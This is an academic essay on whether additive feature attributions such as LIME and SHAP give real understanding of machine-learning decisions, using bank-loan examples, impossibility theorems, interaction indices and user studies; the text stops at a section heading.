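1. The explanation model computes a different function from the original.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two. A simple model that matched every output would make the original unnecessary, so some mismatch is to be expected. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds a computational reason, citing proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that finding explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, likewise defends putting interpretability ahead of a full account of how a network computes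 its predictions.

Fleisher rejects the third premise because the ideal gas law has both faults, yet students understand gases better after learning it. The main example is LIME. To fit its linear model to a refused loan application, LIME creates many variants of the application with, say, a different salary or total debt, uses the original model to classify each one, and gives the most weight to the variants closest to the real application.

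According to Fleisher, LIME has three benefits that are also signs of idealisation. First, it simplifies, since a person could calculate its linear model by hand. Second, it flags unimportant features by setting them to zero. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was using the snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. Third, it focuses attention on one pattern by suppressing others.

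Fleisher illustrates focusing with vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed. A 1984 model explains how this habit could evolve by treating sharing as a repeated game in which helping benefits the helper in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Unlike interactions in a thin gas, the facts this leaves out affect the outcome, but biologists set them aside because they would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

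Additive explanations need this second kind of defence whenever interactions affect the output. But focusing on one pattern is useful only if it is the pattern the reader wants. Fleisher argues that LIME's focus on nearby cases suits loan applicants, who can make small changes more easily than large ones. This argument does not fully apply to SHAP, which compares the applicant with a baseline that may be very different from her. Flagging also depends on the reader. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but an applicant who sees a zero beside a feature may think the feature had no effect.

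Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle prevents explanation methods from providing understanding, and successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher concedes that the methods often disagree and that people can manipulate them, and would judge each explanation model as scientists judge their own models, by its fit with the evidence and its predictions. This kind of testing is in one respect easier for a bank than for a biologist, because the bank can run the model being explained on any case it likes.

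### Sullivan's test

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows what these methods aim at without showing that they achieve it. SIDEs, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'", is a procedure for checking. It has four steps:

1. **Purpose.** Decide what the explanation is for in this setting, and what it should be for.
2. **Practice.** Identify how the method simplifies, and what justifies simplifying in that way for that purpose.
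3. **Ideals and rules.** State the values behind the practice and turn them into a test that an explanation can pass or fail.
4. **Presentation.** Check that readers understand the purpose of the explanation and its limits.

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard at every step and the steps fit together. For the second step, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods use minimalist idealisation, a theory from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Minimalist idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. This standard is stricter than Fleisher's focusing, since the bat model would fail it.

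The third step then needs a rule for deciding whether an explanation has kept the right factors. Sullivan considers three, where b is the original model and e is the explanation model:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Map | e(x) = b(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | Removing any features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the original model's decision unchanged |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold |

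LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best feature-attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often did worse. Passing the rule still would not be enough, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Elimination addresses this problem, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it.

An additive attribution can fail elimination. Suppose a model adds 1 penalty point for living in a certain district and 4 for a high debt ratio, and subtracts 2 for having both. An applicant with both gets 3 points. The district adds 1 point if it is added first and subtracts 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero, and all 3 points are attributed to the debt ratio. These shares add up correctly, but if the applicant lived elsewhere, the penalty would be 4, and a bank that refuses applicants at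 4 points would refuse this one.

### Two readers of the same attribution

Suppose first that the reader is a data scientist at the bank who wants to know whether the model uses the district at all. Attributions are a reasonable way to find out, because the data scientist can compute them for thousands of applicants, and everyone in the district without a high debt ratio will have a share of 1 point. A misleading zero for some applicants does little harm, so the probability rule is good enough, as Sullivan suggests it could be for debugging. The presentation is also less of a problem for someone who can rerun the model.

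This verdict assumes that nobody built the model to deceive. Sullivan cites an experiment in which Slack and colleagues hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Their model relied on the feature for real cases but not for the artificial ones the methods generate. An outside auditor who distrusts the bank therefore needs a stricter rule than the bank's own data scientist, even though both are looking for the same fault.

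The refused applicant gets one letter about one decision, so it helps her little that such letters are usually right. Sullivan notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. The applicant may instead want recourse, meaning changes she could make to reverse the refusal. The attribution does not serve that purpose, as the example of the three banks showed.

Recourse also requires knowledge of the world. An explanation of how the model works may treat each feature as separately adjustable, because the bank can change any number in its computer. But the applicant can't change each feature separately, because borrowing money to clear an overdue bill, for example, raises her debt ratio. Sullivan therefore holds that recourse needs at least an approximate causal model of how the features affect one another. A survey by Karimi and colleagues, which Sullivan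 cites, found that most work on recourse does not aim for one.

Counterfactual explanations can fail the test too. If the applicant's race or gender made the biggest difference to the decision, advice on what to change must omit it, so good advice can conceal discrimination. Sullivan considers the omission legitimate as long as the letter is clearly presented as advice and not as an explanation of the decision. On this view, legitimacy depends heavily on the letter's wording, and an applicant who suspects discrimination would still need a separate explanation.

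Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common among both attribution and counterfactual methods. The analysis is qualitative and depends on the minimalist assumption, so a method that fails could still succeed under another practice. One alternative is to use several models with different strengths, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. A bank could combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. This would also make deception harder, since the attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan suspects that combining methods suits engineers auditing a model better than other readers.

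### Interpretation as a step between explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that even the most complex neural network already has an explanation. Given the input, the weights of all the connections and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, anyone with enough time could deduce the classification. Extra connections make this deduction longer, but it is still an explanation, although people cannot understand it. In their account, simplification happens during interpretation, when we turn an explanation into another that is easier to understand.

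We can do this by narrowing the explanation to fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is a simpler explanation, and it is exactly true. For an input of −1 it is wrong. We can also replace the model's function f with a more understandable function g that gives similar outputs, and measure the gap between them, for example by

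∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

Erasmus and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP as covering only some cases and approximating the model within them. A bank can therefore ask separately which cases an explanation covers and how accurate it is for those cases. Narrow coverage may not be a problem for a data scientist studying one decision, but it is more serious for a refused applicant who hopes to reapply with a different credit file, which the explanation may not cover.

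Erasmus and colleagues also warn against presuming that only simple or linear models are understandable. They cite studies in which people did well with short lists of rules and linear models with few terms, but because understanding depends on the person, they would not rule out non-linear explanations in advance. This is close to Hancox-Li and Kumar's complaint about additivity, although Erasmus and colleagues are defending interpretation methods in general.

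Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explanation and interpretation rather stipulative. They argue that researchers who want a more interpretable model are usually trying to understand the model itself, not to simplify an explanation they already have. This is a fair objection to the terminology, but the underlying idea is still useful because comparing a short explanation with a full one shows what was lost in the simplification.

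### Pursuing the aims directly

If we judge explanations by their purpose, we may find that something else serves it better. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people often want interpretability only as a means, and that treating this one possible solution as the goal narrows the search for others. A bank worried about discrimination could compare how often it refuses equally creditworthy people from different groups, without explaining any single refusal.

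Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. A person asked why they gave an answer would not normally describe which neurons fired. Similarly, a perfect account of the path through a neural network might not give an applicant any reason that justifies refusing her. An additive explanation such as "minus 10 for debt ratio" also describes what the model did, but does not show whether the bank should hold that debt ratio against her.

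Krishnan acknowledges that the argument has limits. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's statement that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Some purposes also seem to require an explanation. Beisbart and Räz agree that people who claim a right to explanation mostly want a justification, but point out that giving the reasons for a decision involves explaining it to some extent. Fleisher adds that the reasons have to be true. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, the decision must actually have been based on her income.

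So Krishnan's advice works best for aims that concern a model's overall record, such as accuracy or equal treatment of groups. Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Grote argues that a model's opacity matters to the extent that it undermines two purposes. The first is making sure the model works beyond the data it learned from, and the second is helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Testing a model on patients from other hospitals serves the first purpose without explaining how the model works.

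More recent work tries to measure how well an explanation serves a purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes specifying a decision task and calculating how much an explanation could add to what people can do without it. It reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations could help people much more in spotting fake hotel reviews than in judging whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations improved performance only in the first task, and the calculation would have predicted that they would not help in the second.

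*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also concerns fake reviews, warns that explanations designed only to be faithful to the model may be useless to people, while those designed only to be helpful may have little to do with what the model did. A bank that wants its explanations to be useful still needs them to be faithful, because advice based on a false picture of the model will eventually fail the applicant.

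### Common ground with the critics, and a rejoinder

Defenders of idealisation agree with Hancox-Li and Kumar that whether an additive explanation is appropriate depends on its purpose, and that a mathematical proof cannot settle this. The Dutch nitrogen model even fits the critics' account of additivity, since its designers simplified it to save computation and farmers bore the consequences.

A defender of additivity can answer the objection that it does not hold in the real world by pointing out that the ideal gas law does not either. The defender can also argue that depending on a purpose is not a defect, because every useful representation does. On this view, critics need to identify a reader and show that the simplification distorts something that reader needs. They can do this for the refused applicant but hardly for the data scientist, and a general case against additivity would have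 to cover both.

The critics reply that someone must choose the purpose. Physicists use the ideal gas law for purposes they choose themselves, and they know the law's limits, whereas the bank's applicants have to live with an explanation that other people chose. Sullivan's first step includes asking what purpose an explanation should have, but the test provides no method for answering. A bank could declare that its letters exist only to list the factors it considered, and an additive attribution might then pass all four steps. Sullivan guards against declaring a new kind of idealisation legitimate simply by saying so, and requires the purpose to be appropriate to the setting, but the bank and the applicant may disagree about what is appropriate.

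The same objection applies to Fleisher's argument. Fleisher justifies LIME's focus by appealing to the interests of "stakeholders", but these include developers, the organisations that use the model and the people it is used to judge, whose interests can conflict. The calculation in *Explanations are a Means to an End* also needs a stated task and a measure of success. A bank that counts avoided defaults will value explanations differently from an applicant who counts the loans she was wrongly denied.

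This rejoinder shows that calling an additive explanation an idealisation cannot by itself justify sending it to the applicant. The bank must also defend the purpose it chose on her behalf. Simplifications can still be judged by their purpose, and Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on that idea themselves when they ask for explanations designed around people's needs.

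## What additive explanations leave out

If a simplification fails only when it drops something the reader needed, critics of additivity have to identify what additivity drops. Part of what it drops is information about coalitions of features. Sarpong and Commey note that recording the worth of every coalition of d features takes 2ᵈ − 1 numbers; an attribution has only d. For a bank that uses four features, an attribution reduces 15 numbers to 4.

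*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as a large null space, a large set of changes to a game that leave every Shapley value the same. With two features, the only such change is to raise or lower the value of each feature alone by the same amount while keeping the total constant. The AND, OR and averaging banks differ only in this way, so their shares are identical. The loss matters if people use attributions to answer questions that depend on the missing numbers.

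### Attributions and the effect of a small change

People often want to know whether raising a feature would raise the output. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) warned against inferring this from a Shapley value. They describe a model with one input x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an output of 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input's Shapley value is +2. Because 2 is the model's highest possible output, any change to x would lower it, though someone hoping for a higher output might take the plus sign as a reason to increase x.

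Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here is weaker than in Shapley's axiom because it applies only to models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature. It requires each feature to receive the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

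The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an average over training data almost always does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave.

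Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user might want to know whether a credit score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own income, and has to decide from the attributions alone, with a coin toss if necessary. The specificity of the user's rule is its lowest chance of answering "rises" across all the models in which the score rises. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "falls" across all those in which the score falls. The theorem states that

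specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs models that differ in the way the user cares about but have the same attributions. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000, the baseline income is 20,000, and two models use only income. In the first, the score rises steadily from 50 at the baseline to 60 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 50 at the baseline to 70 at 30,000, then falls to 60 at 40,000 and keeps falling. Linearity lets us treat each as a one-feature model, and completeness then sets income's attribution at 60 − 50 = +10 in both, even though a pay rise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and reduce it in the second.

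Neither of these models contains an interaction between features. Hancox-Li and Kumar's first premise was that additive attributions suit linear models with independent features, and the example shows that this premise does not extend to all additive models. A model can be a sum of single-feature curves and still behave, near the applicant, in a way that its attributions don't show.

Completeness causes most of the problem. The gradient is linear but not complete, and for smooth models it always shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. It can do this because it ignores the baseline, but for the same reason it misses larger changes. Methods that give up completeness can still fail in other ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that any attribution method whose numbers vary continuously with the input can produce bad advice near a decision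 boundary.

The definitions are severe because they judge a rule by its performance on the least favourable model, which may be more contrived than most real models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues give a result about averages, for curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, with n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline split evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a lies between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens 31% of the time.

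### What the tests found

The same team tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including one on credit approval, and three of them images. For each dataset they trained 10 networks and examined 20 cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. This showed whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well a user could have guessed these answers from the attributions.

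SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Three methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on image data. The results were similar whether the researchers moved features by as little as 1% of their range or as much as half, so the failure isn't confined to tiny changes.

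The failure on the first question probably comes partly from how the researchers interpreted the sign of an attribution. They took a large positive attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But if a bank's model favours higher incomes, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for it, even though a pay rise would help. That interpretation fails even for a linear model, unless the user also checks which side of the baseline the applicant is on. For Integrated Gradients, the researchers also tried a baseline with every feature at its minimum, where this confusion cannot arise, and the results were generally better, though often still near guessing. The tests are fair to current practice because they use attributions as published work does, but they are a less fair test of what a careful reader could learn from them. This objection doesn't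 apply to the question about sensitivity, which uses only the size of the attribution.

Misreadings of this kind also occur in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study by Liu and colleagues, who calculated Shapley values for the effect of cancer trials' eligibility criteria on the hazard ratio for survival, which compares death rates between groups of patients. Liu and colleagues concluded that values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". This inference is unsafe because a criterion that raises the hazard ratio alongside some criteria and lowers it alongside others can average out to zero, as the district did in the earlier penalty example. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either keeps a criterion or drops it.

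Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the task and then query the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, the user varies the feature and watches the output. The user needs some limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the queries could miss a narrow spike between them. Suppose someone suspects that a model uses a watermark covering 10 pixels of an X-ray. For a model with such a limit, the team calculates that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method can't replace attributions in general, although it takes few queries for an applicant with only two problems.

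### Rankings that change on retraining

Many users look only at which feature comes first. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning correlated closely enough that a model can use one in place of another. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair without ties, which is unrelated to whether the shares sum to the output.

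The proof takes four lines. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and a second run on the same data produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income comes first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction.

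The only premise is that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, and they argue that it is unavoidable for standard training methods when features are interchangeable. They wrote the proofs in Lean 4, which lets a computer check every step. The development has 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, but the central theorem uses none of the axioms, only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed two inconsistencies in the original axioms.

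The team uses the axioms to estimate how large the problem is. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, one formula predicts that when features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature will appear in 5.26 times as many splits as each of the others. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, and the team describes such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The instability appeared in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

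Their credit example involves annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, they write, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the reason in a lender's letter depends on a random seed. An exactly even split requires interchangeable features, which these two are not, so in practice one may rank first more often. They propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are symmetric.

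This theorem counts less against additivity than its title suggests. The proof doesn't use the requirement that shares sum to a total, so the theorem applies to any score that ranks features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. The value of stability also depends on the reader. A scientist who wants to know which feature predicts default should worry if the answer changes with the seed. The refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, and an average over 24 models that the bank didn't use to assess her application could give her a false reason. If a different seed would have changed the reason, her complaint is with how the bank makes decisions.

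### Choices that the axioms leave open

Shapley's axioms don't determine what to do with the features outside a coalition. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, describe three main approaches. One puts in fixed baseline values. The others average over values from the data, either ignoring what is already known about the applicant or taking it into account:

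- independent replacement: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- correlated replacement: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's own values for the features in the coalition S, and X_R for random values of the remaining features.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a penalty of 4 points times the number of standard deviations by which their debt ratio exceeds the average, and ignores age. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both features, which follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. If missing features are replaced with values drawn independently of the known ones, her debt ratio gets all 4 points and her age gets none. If the replacements instead reflect the correlation, knowing only her age raises her expected penalty from 0 to 2, because people her age tend to have higher debt ratios. Her debt ratio then gets 3 points and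 her age gets 1. Both divisions are Shapley values that sum to 4.

Kumar and colleagues call this choice a catch-22. Correlated replacement requires a model of how all the features relate to one another, and the results also depend on which features someone decides to list. In the AND bank, suppose that both problems are rare and unrelated, so that knowing about only one leaves the expected score near 0. The late payment and the debt ratio get about one half each. Now suppose the file also records the debt ratio in a second format. No real applicant's score changes, but the late payment's share rises to two thirds, and the two versions of the debt ratio get one sixth each. The shares must still sum to the same total, so giving the new feature a share changes the others. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of two duplicates is a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of the same function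 can give different results.

Independent replacement gives no credit to a feature the model ignores, but like Breiman's shuffling, it runs the model on impossible cases. If a file contains debt, income and the ratio of the two, the method will change the income without updating the ratio. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness to hide discrimination from SHAP.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who included both developers of SHAP, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither option is a flaw and that the application determines which to use. They called independent replacement true to the model and correlated replacement true to the data, and supported their argument with two tests.

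For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. Rankings from independent replacement lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's independent Shapley value in a linear model is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale they used. They also didn't consider whether applicants could make the changes, even though the features included age.

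In their other test, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, then ranked the genes. Correlated replacement recovered more of the 40. This suits a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who doesn't care which of several correlated genes one particular model picked. They also found that a different regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, could find the relevant genes without correlated replacement.

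In another example, which used health surveys of 25,535 people, correlated replacement assigned importance to body mass index even though the mortality model did not use it. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examines the same choice in fairness auditing and compares the two versions on an income prediction task.

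The dispute continues. Enouen and Liu regard independent replacement as a computational shortcut, and challenge those who defend it as a causal method to say which of their favourite datasets have independent features. But they conclude that justifying the technique for the application at hand matters most. Chen and colleagues share this view, which implies that the axioms don't determine the explanation.

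### Giving interactions their own numbers

The most direct mathematical repair is an interaction index, which reports joint effects separately. For two features, the Shapley–Taylor index gives one number for what each feature does alone and a third for what having both adds. The three numbers are 0, 0 and 1 at the AND bank; ½, ½ and 0 at the bank that averages; and 1, 1 and −1 at the OR bank, so the applicant can tell the banks apart.

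The difficulty returns with a third feature. Suppose a bank gives a score of 1 only to applicants with three problems at once, and its explanations cover single features and pairs. The three-way effect has to go somewhere, and the formulas that Enouen and Liu collect put it in different places:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ⅓ | not reported | 1 |
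| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-SHAP and k-Shapley | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

The problems don't lower the score individually, though a reader of the last row might think they do. Faith-SHAP gives the closest fit to the model over all coalitions, while Shapley–Taylor gives each single effect exactly and divides the remainder among the pairs. A user has to decide which property matters more, much as a SHAP user has to decide how to divide a two-way effect.

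The numbers also still depend on the choice of baseline. The AND bank's three numbers are 0, 0 and 1 when the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, but ¼, ¼ and ¼ when it is a population in which half the people have each problem, independently.

Including every interaction would remove the arbitrary divisions, but the explanation would be too long to read. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 triples. An explanation limited to single features and pairs contains 210 numbers, and one with every interaction contains 1,048,575.

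Generalised additive models apply the same idea to the model itself. The bank builds its model as a sum of curves, one for each feature, and may add surfaces for selected pairs:

f(x) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The curve provides information that Bilodeau and colleagues showed attributions lack. In the income example, it shows whether the score rises or falls around 40,000. A single share can't show this because it is only the difference in height between two points on the curve.

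The bank still has to choose the pairs, and any interaction it leaves out is missing from both the decisions and the explanation. If Hoadley's experience with scorecards is typical of lending, leaving out interactions may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the loss could be larger elsewhere. Enouen and Liu note that these models can represent any function if they include enough interactions, but become harder to interpret as they grow. Correlated features are a problem here too, since different sets of curves can produce nearly the same predictions.

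### Adding causes, changing axioms

Causal versions of the Shapley value address a different gap. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where education also affects seniority. Independent replacement sets a person's education without letting it affect seniority. Correlated replacement lets seniority respond but also adjusts the person's age, although nobody gets older by receiving a degree. The do-Shapley value instead defines a coalition's worth as the expected outcome if someone intervened to set those features:

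v(S) = E[ Y | do(S = s) ]

The attribution to education then includes its effect through seniority, and age stays as it was. This is closer to the effect an applicant would experience if she borrowed money to clear an overdue bill.

Somebody has to supply the causal graph, which shows what causes what. Parafita and colleagues assume it is known. They make the calculation more practical by training one causal model to answer every query and by skipping redundant coalitions, though the exact calculation still grows exponentially. An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, works with partial causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects, which gives up symmetry. It would also solve the problem of the duplicated debt ratio if one version were known to derive from the other, but Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much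 causal knowledge the analyst puts in. Enouen and Liu ask why anyone with a perfect causal model would need a black box. Causal methods also still divide the result into shares, so if the applicant's two problems are equally common and neither causes the other, she still gets two equal numbers from the AND bank and two equal numbers from the OR bank.

Other researchers would replace the axioms. Li and colleagues drop linearity, which they blame for the large null space, and keep the other requirements. On a test that adds features in order of importance, their methods did better than variants that dropped completeness instead. But the remaining requirements already force equal shares at all three banks, so dropping linearity cannot recover what the applicant needs. Changing methods while keeping the axioms may help even less, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives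 a formal argument that methods satisfying the axioms behind Integrated Gradients tend to produce similar attributions.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, start from a single "minimal" axiom that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Shapley values violate this axiom. In the paper's demonstration, the outcome depends on one feature alone, but a second feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first also gets credit. The axiom suits a scientist looking for a short list of useful measurements, but two duplicate features would both score zero, however useful they were, because each provides the same information as the other. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function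 of the others.

They call importance "inherently subjective" and don't present their axiom as definitive. They compare it with axioms by Verdinelli and Wasserman, one of which requires that correlation between features not affect importance. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on the aim. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of house prices. Someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely would rate both as less important because of this overlap, but someone who only wants useful predictors would not.

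Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four reliability axioms, which require explanations to change little under slight input noise, redundant features, model updates and data shifts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did badly on their benchmark. Their score is 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in the explanation, so a method that gave the same explanation for every input would get a perfect 1. They say their index should complement faithfulness checks, not replace them. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues shows that requiring stability under model updates can also conflict with faithfulness when features are collinear.

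Biccari and colleagues describe a general pattern in which relaxing an axiom admits more attribution rules, but the theorem that had singled one out no longer applies. Someone then has to choose among the rules on other grounds, or add a new axiom and defend it.

### Fitness for a task, or values

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues supports the conclusion that complete and linear attributions are the wrong tool for someone who wants to know how an output responds to a change in one feature. The proof does not show that this question matters more than how to divide the difference in output between an applicant and a baseline, which the same attributions answer correctly by definition. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature gets credit. This, too, is an error only if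 importance is meant to track the paper's logical notion of relevance. A defender of additivity can accept both results and advise people to use attributions only for dividing a difference in output.

So the theorems alone show that additive attributions are unfit for certain tasks, but they don't show that choosing them expresses a value. The choices that the axioms leave open are better evidence about values. SHAP's developers say that the choice between independent and correlated replacement must depend on the application, so they concede that logic doesn't settle it. That is enough for the weakest claim in the critics' case. The duplicated debt ratio supports a stronger claim. If the duplicated feature were sensitive, a bank facing an audit could cut that feature's share of the attribution from one half to one sixth by adding a column to the file. The bank and its applicants would then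 have opposite interests in a decision that looks purely technical.

Hancox-Li and Kumar claim that researchers preferred tractability to complexity. They are right that researchers could have built tools that represent interactions, since several groups have now done so. But these tools remain within formal mathematics, which counts against the idea that starting from what is formally tractable permanently rules out questions about interactions. Additivity also saves readers effort, as well as saving computing time. A bank could easily compute an index of pairs, but the main burden would fall on whoever has to read 210 numbers instead of 20. Mathematics alone can't establish whether the extra 190 would help that person.

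## Whether additive explanations help the people who use them

Defenders of additivity say people find shares easy to understand. Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that the shares may only seem easy to understand. Both claims are about readers, so researchers can test them. Since 2020 they have done so with data scientists, fraud analysts, clinicians and members of the public.

### What a study has to measure

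Asking people whether they like an explanation settles little, because the critics expect them to like it. Their complaint is that readers feel they understand when they don't. Testing it requires other measures. For a loan officer who sees a model's recommendation and an attribution, these would be:

- **Comprehension:** whether the officer can explain what a share means, or work out the model's output from the shares.
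- **Decision accuracy:** whether the officer approves more of the loans that borrowers go on to repay.
- **Error detection:** whether the officer notices when the model is wrong or the data are faulty.
- **Calibrated trust:** whether the officer follows the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, lists over-reliance (following bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice) separately. An explanation that makes people agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

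Many studies measure only whether users are satisfied. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). The researchers did not test whether the nurses read the explanations correctly. The correlation may also have arisen because satisfied nurses were more willing to look.

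### Data scientists and planted faults

Hancox-Li and Kumar based their charge of unjustified confidence on *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study of data scientists by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). The researchers began by watching 11 data scientists each examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and five used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees.

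The researchers prepared six common problems, most of which they planted in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One noticed it, did not know the reason, and decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues concluded that most participants relied too heavily on the tools, while two used them too little.

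In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, 5.6% accurately described what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half did not understand the score at all, often mistaking it for the model's prediction or the true answer. The rest only repeated the axis label. About two thirds of participants still rated the model as ready to deploy.

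Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but not their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy it.

These results are good evidence that people can feel they understand an explanation when they don't, although people who were more confident in their understanding also tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). The results are weaker evidence against additivity, because both tools were additive and nobody worked with a different kind of explanation or with none. Also, the most common mistake was mistaking the score for the prediction, which any poorly labelled number could cause. That error is more basic than the one Hancox-Li and Kumar describe, which is to read a share as the effect of changing one feature.

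Participants read the generalised additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort. This fits the critics' premise that additive explanations suit additive models, since a generalised additive model is a sum. But the two tools drew different charts, which might also have affected the results.

### Real attributions against a placebo

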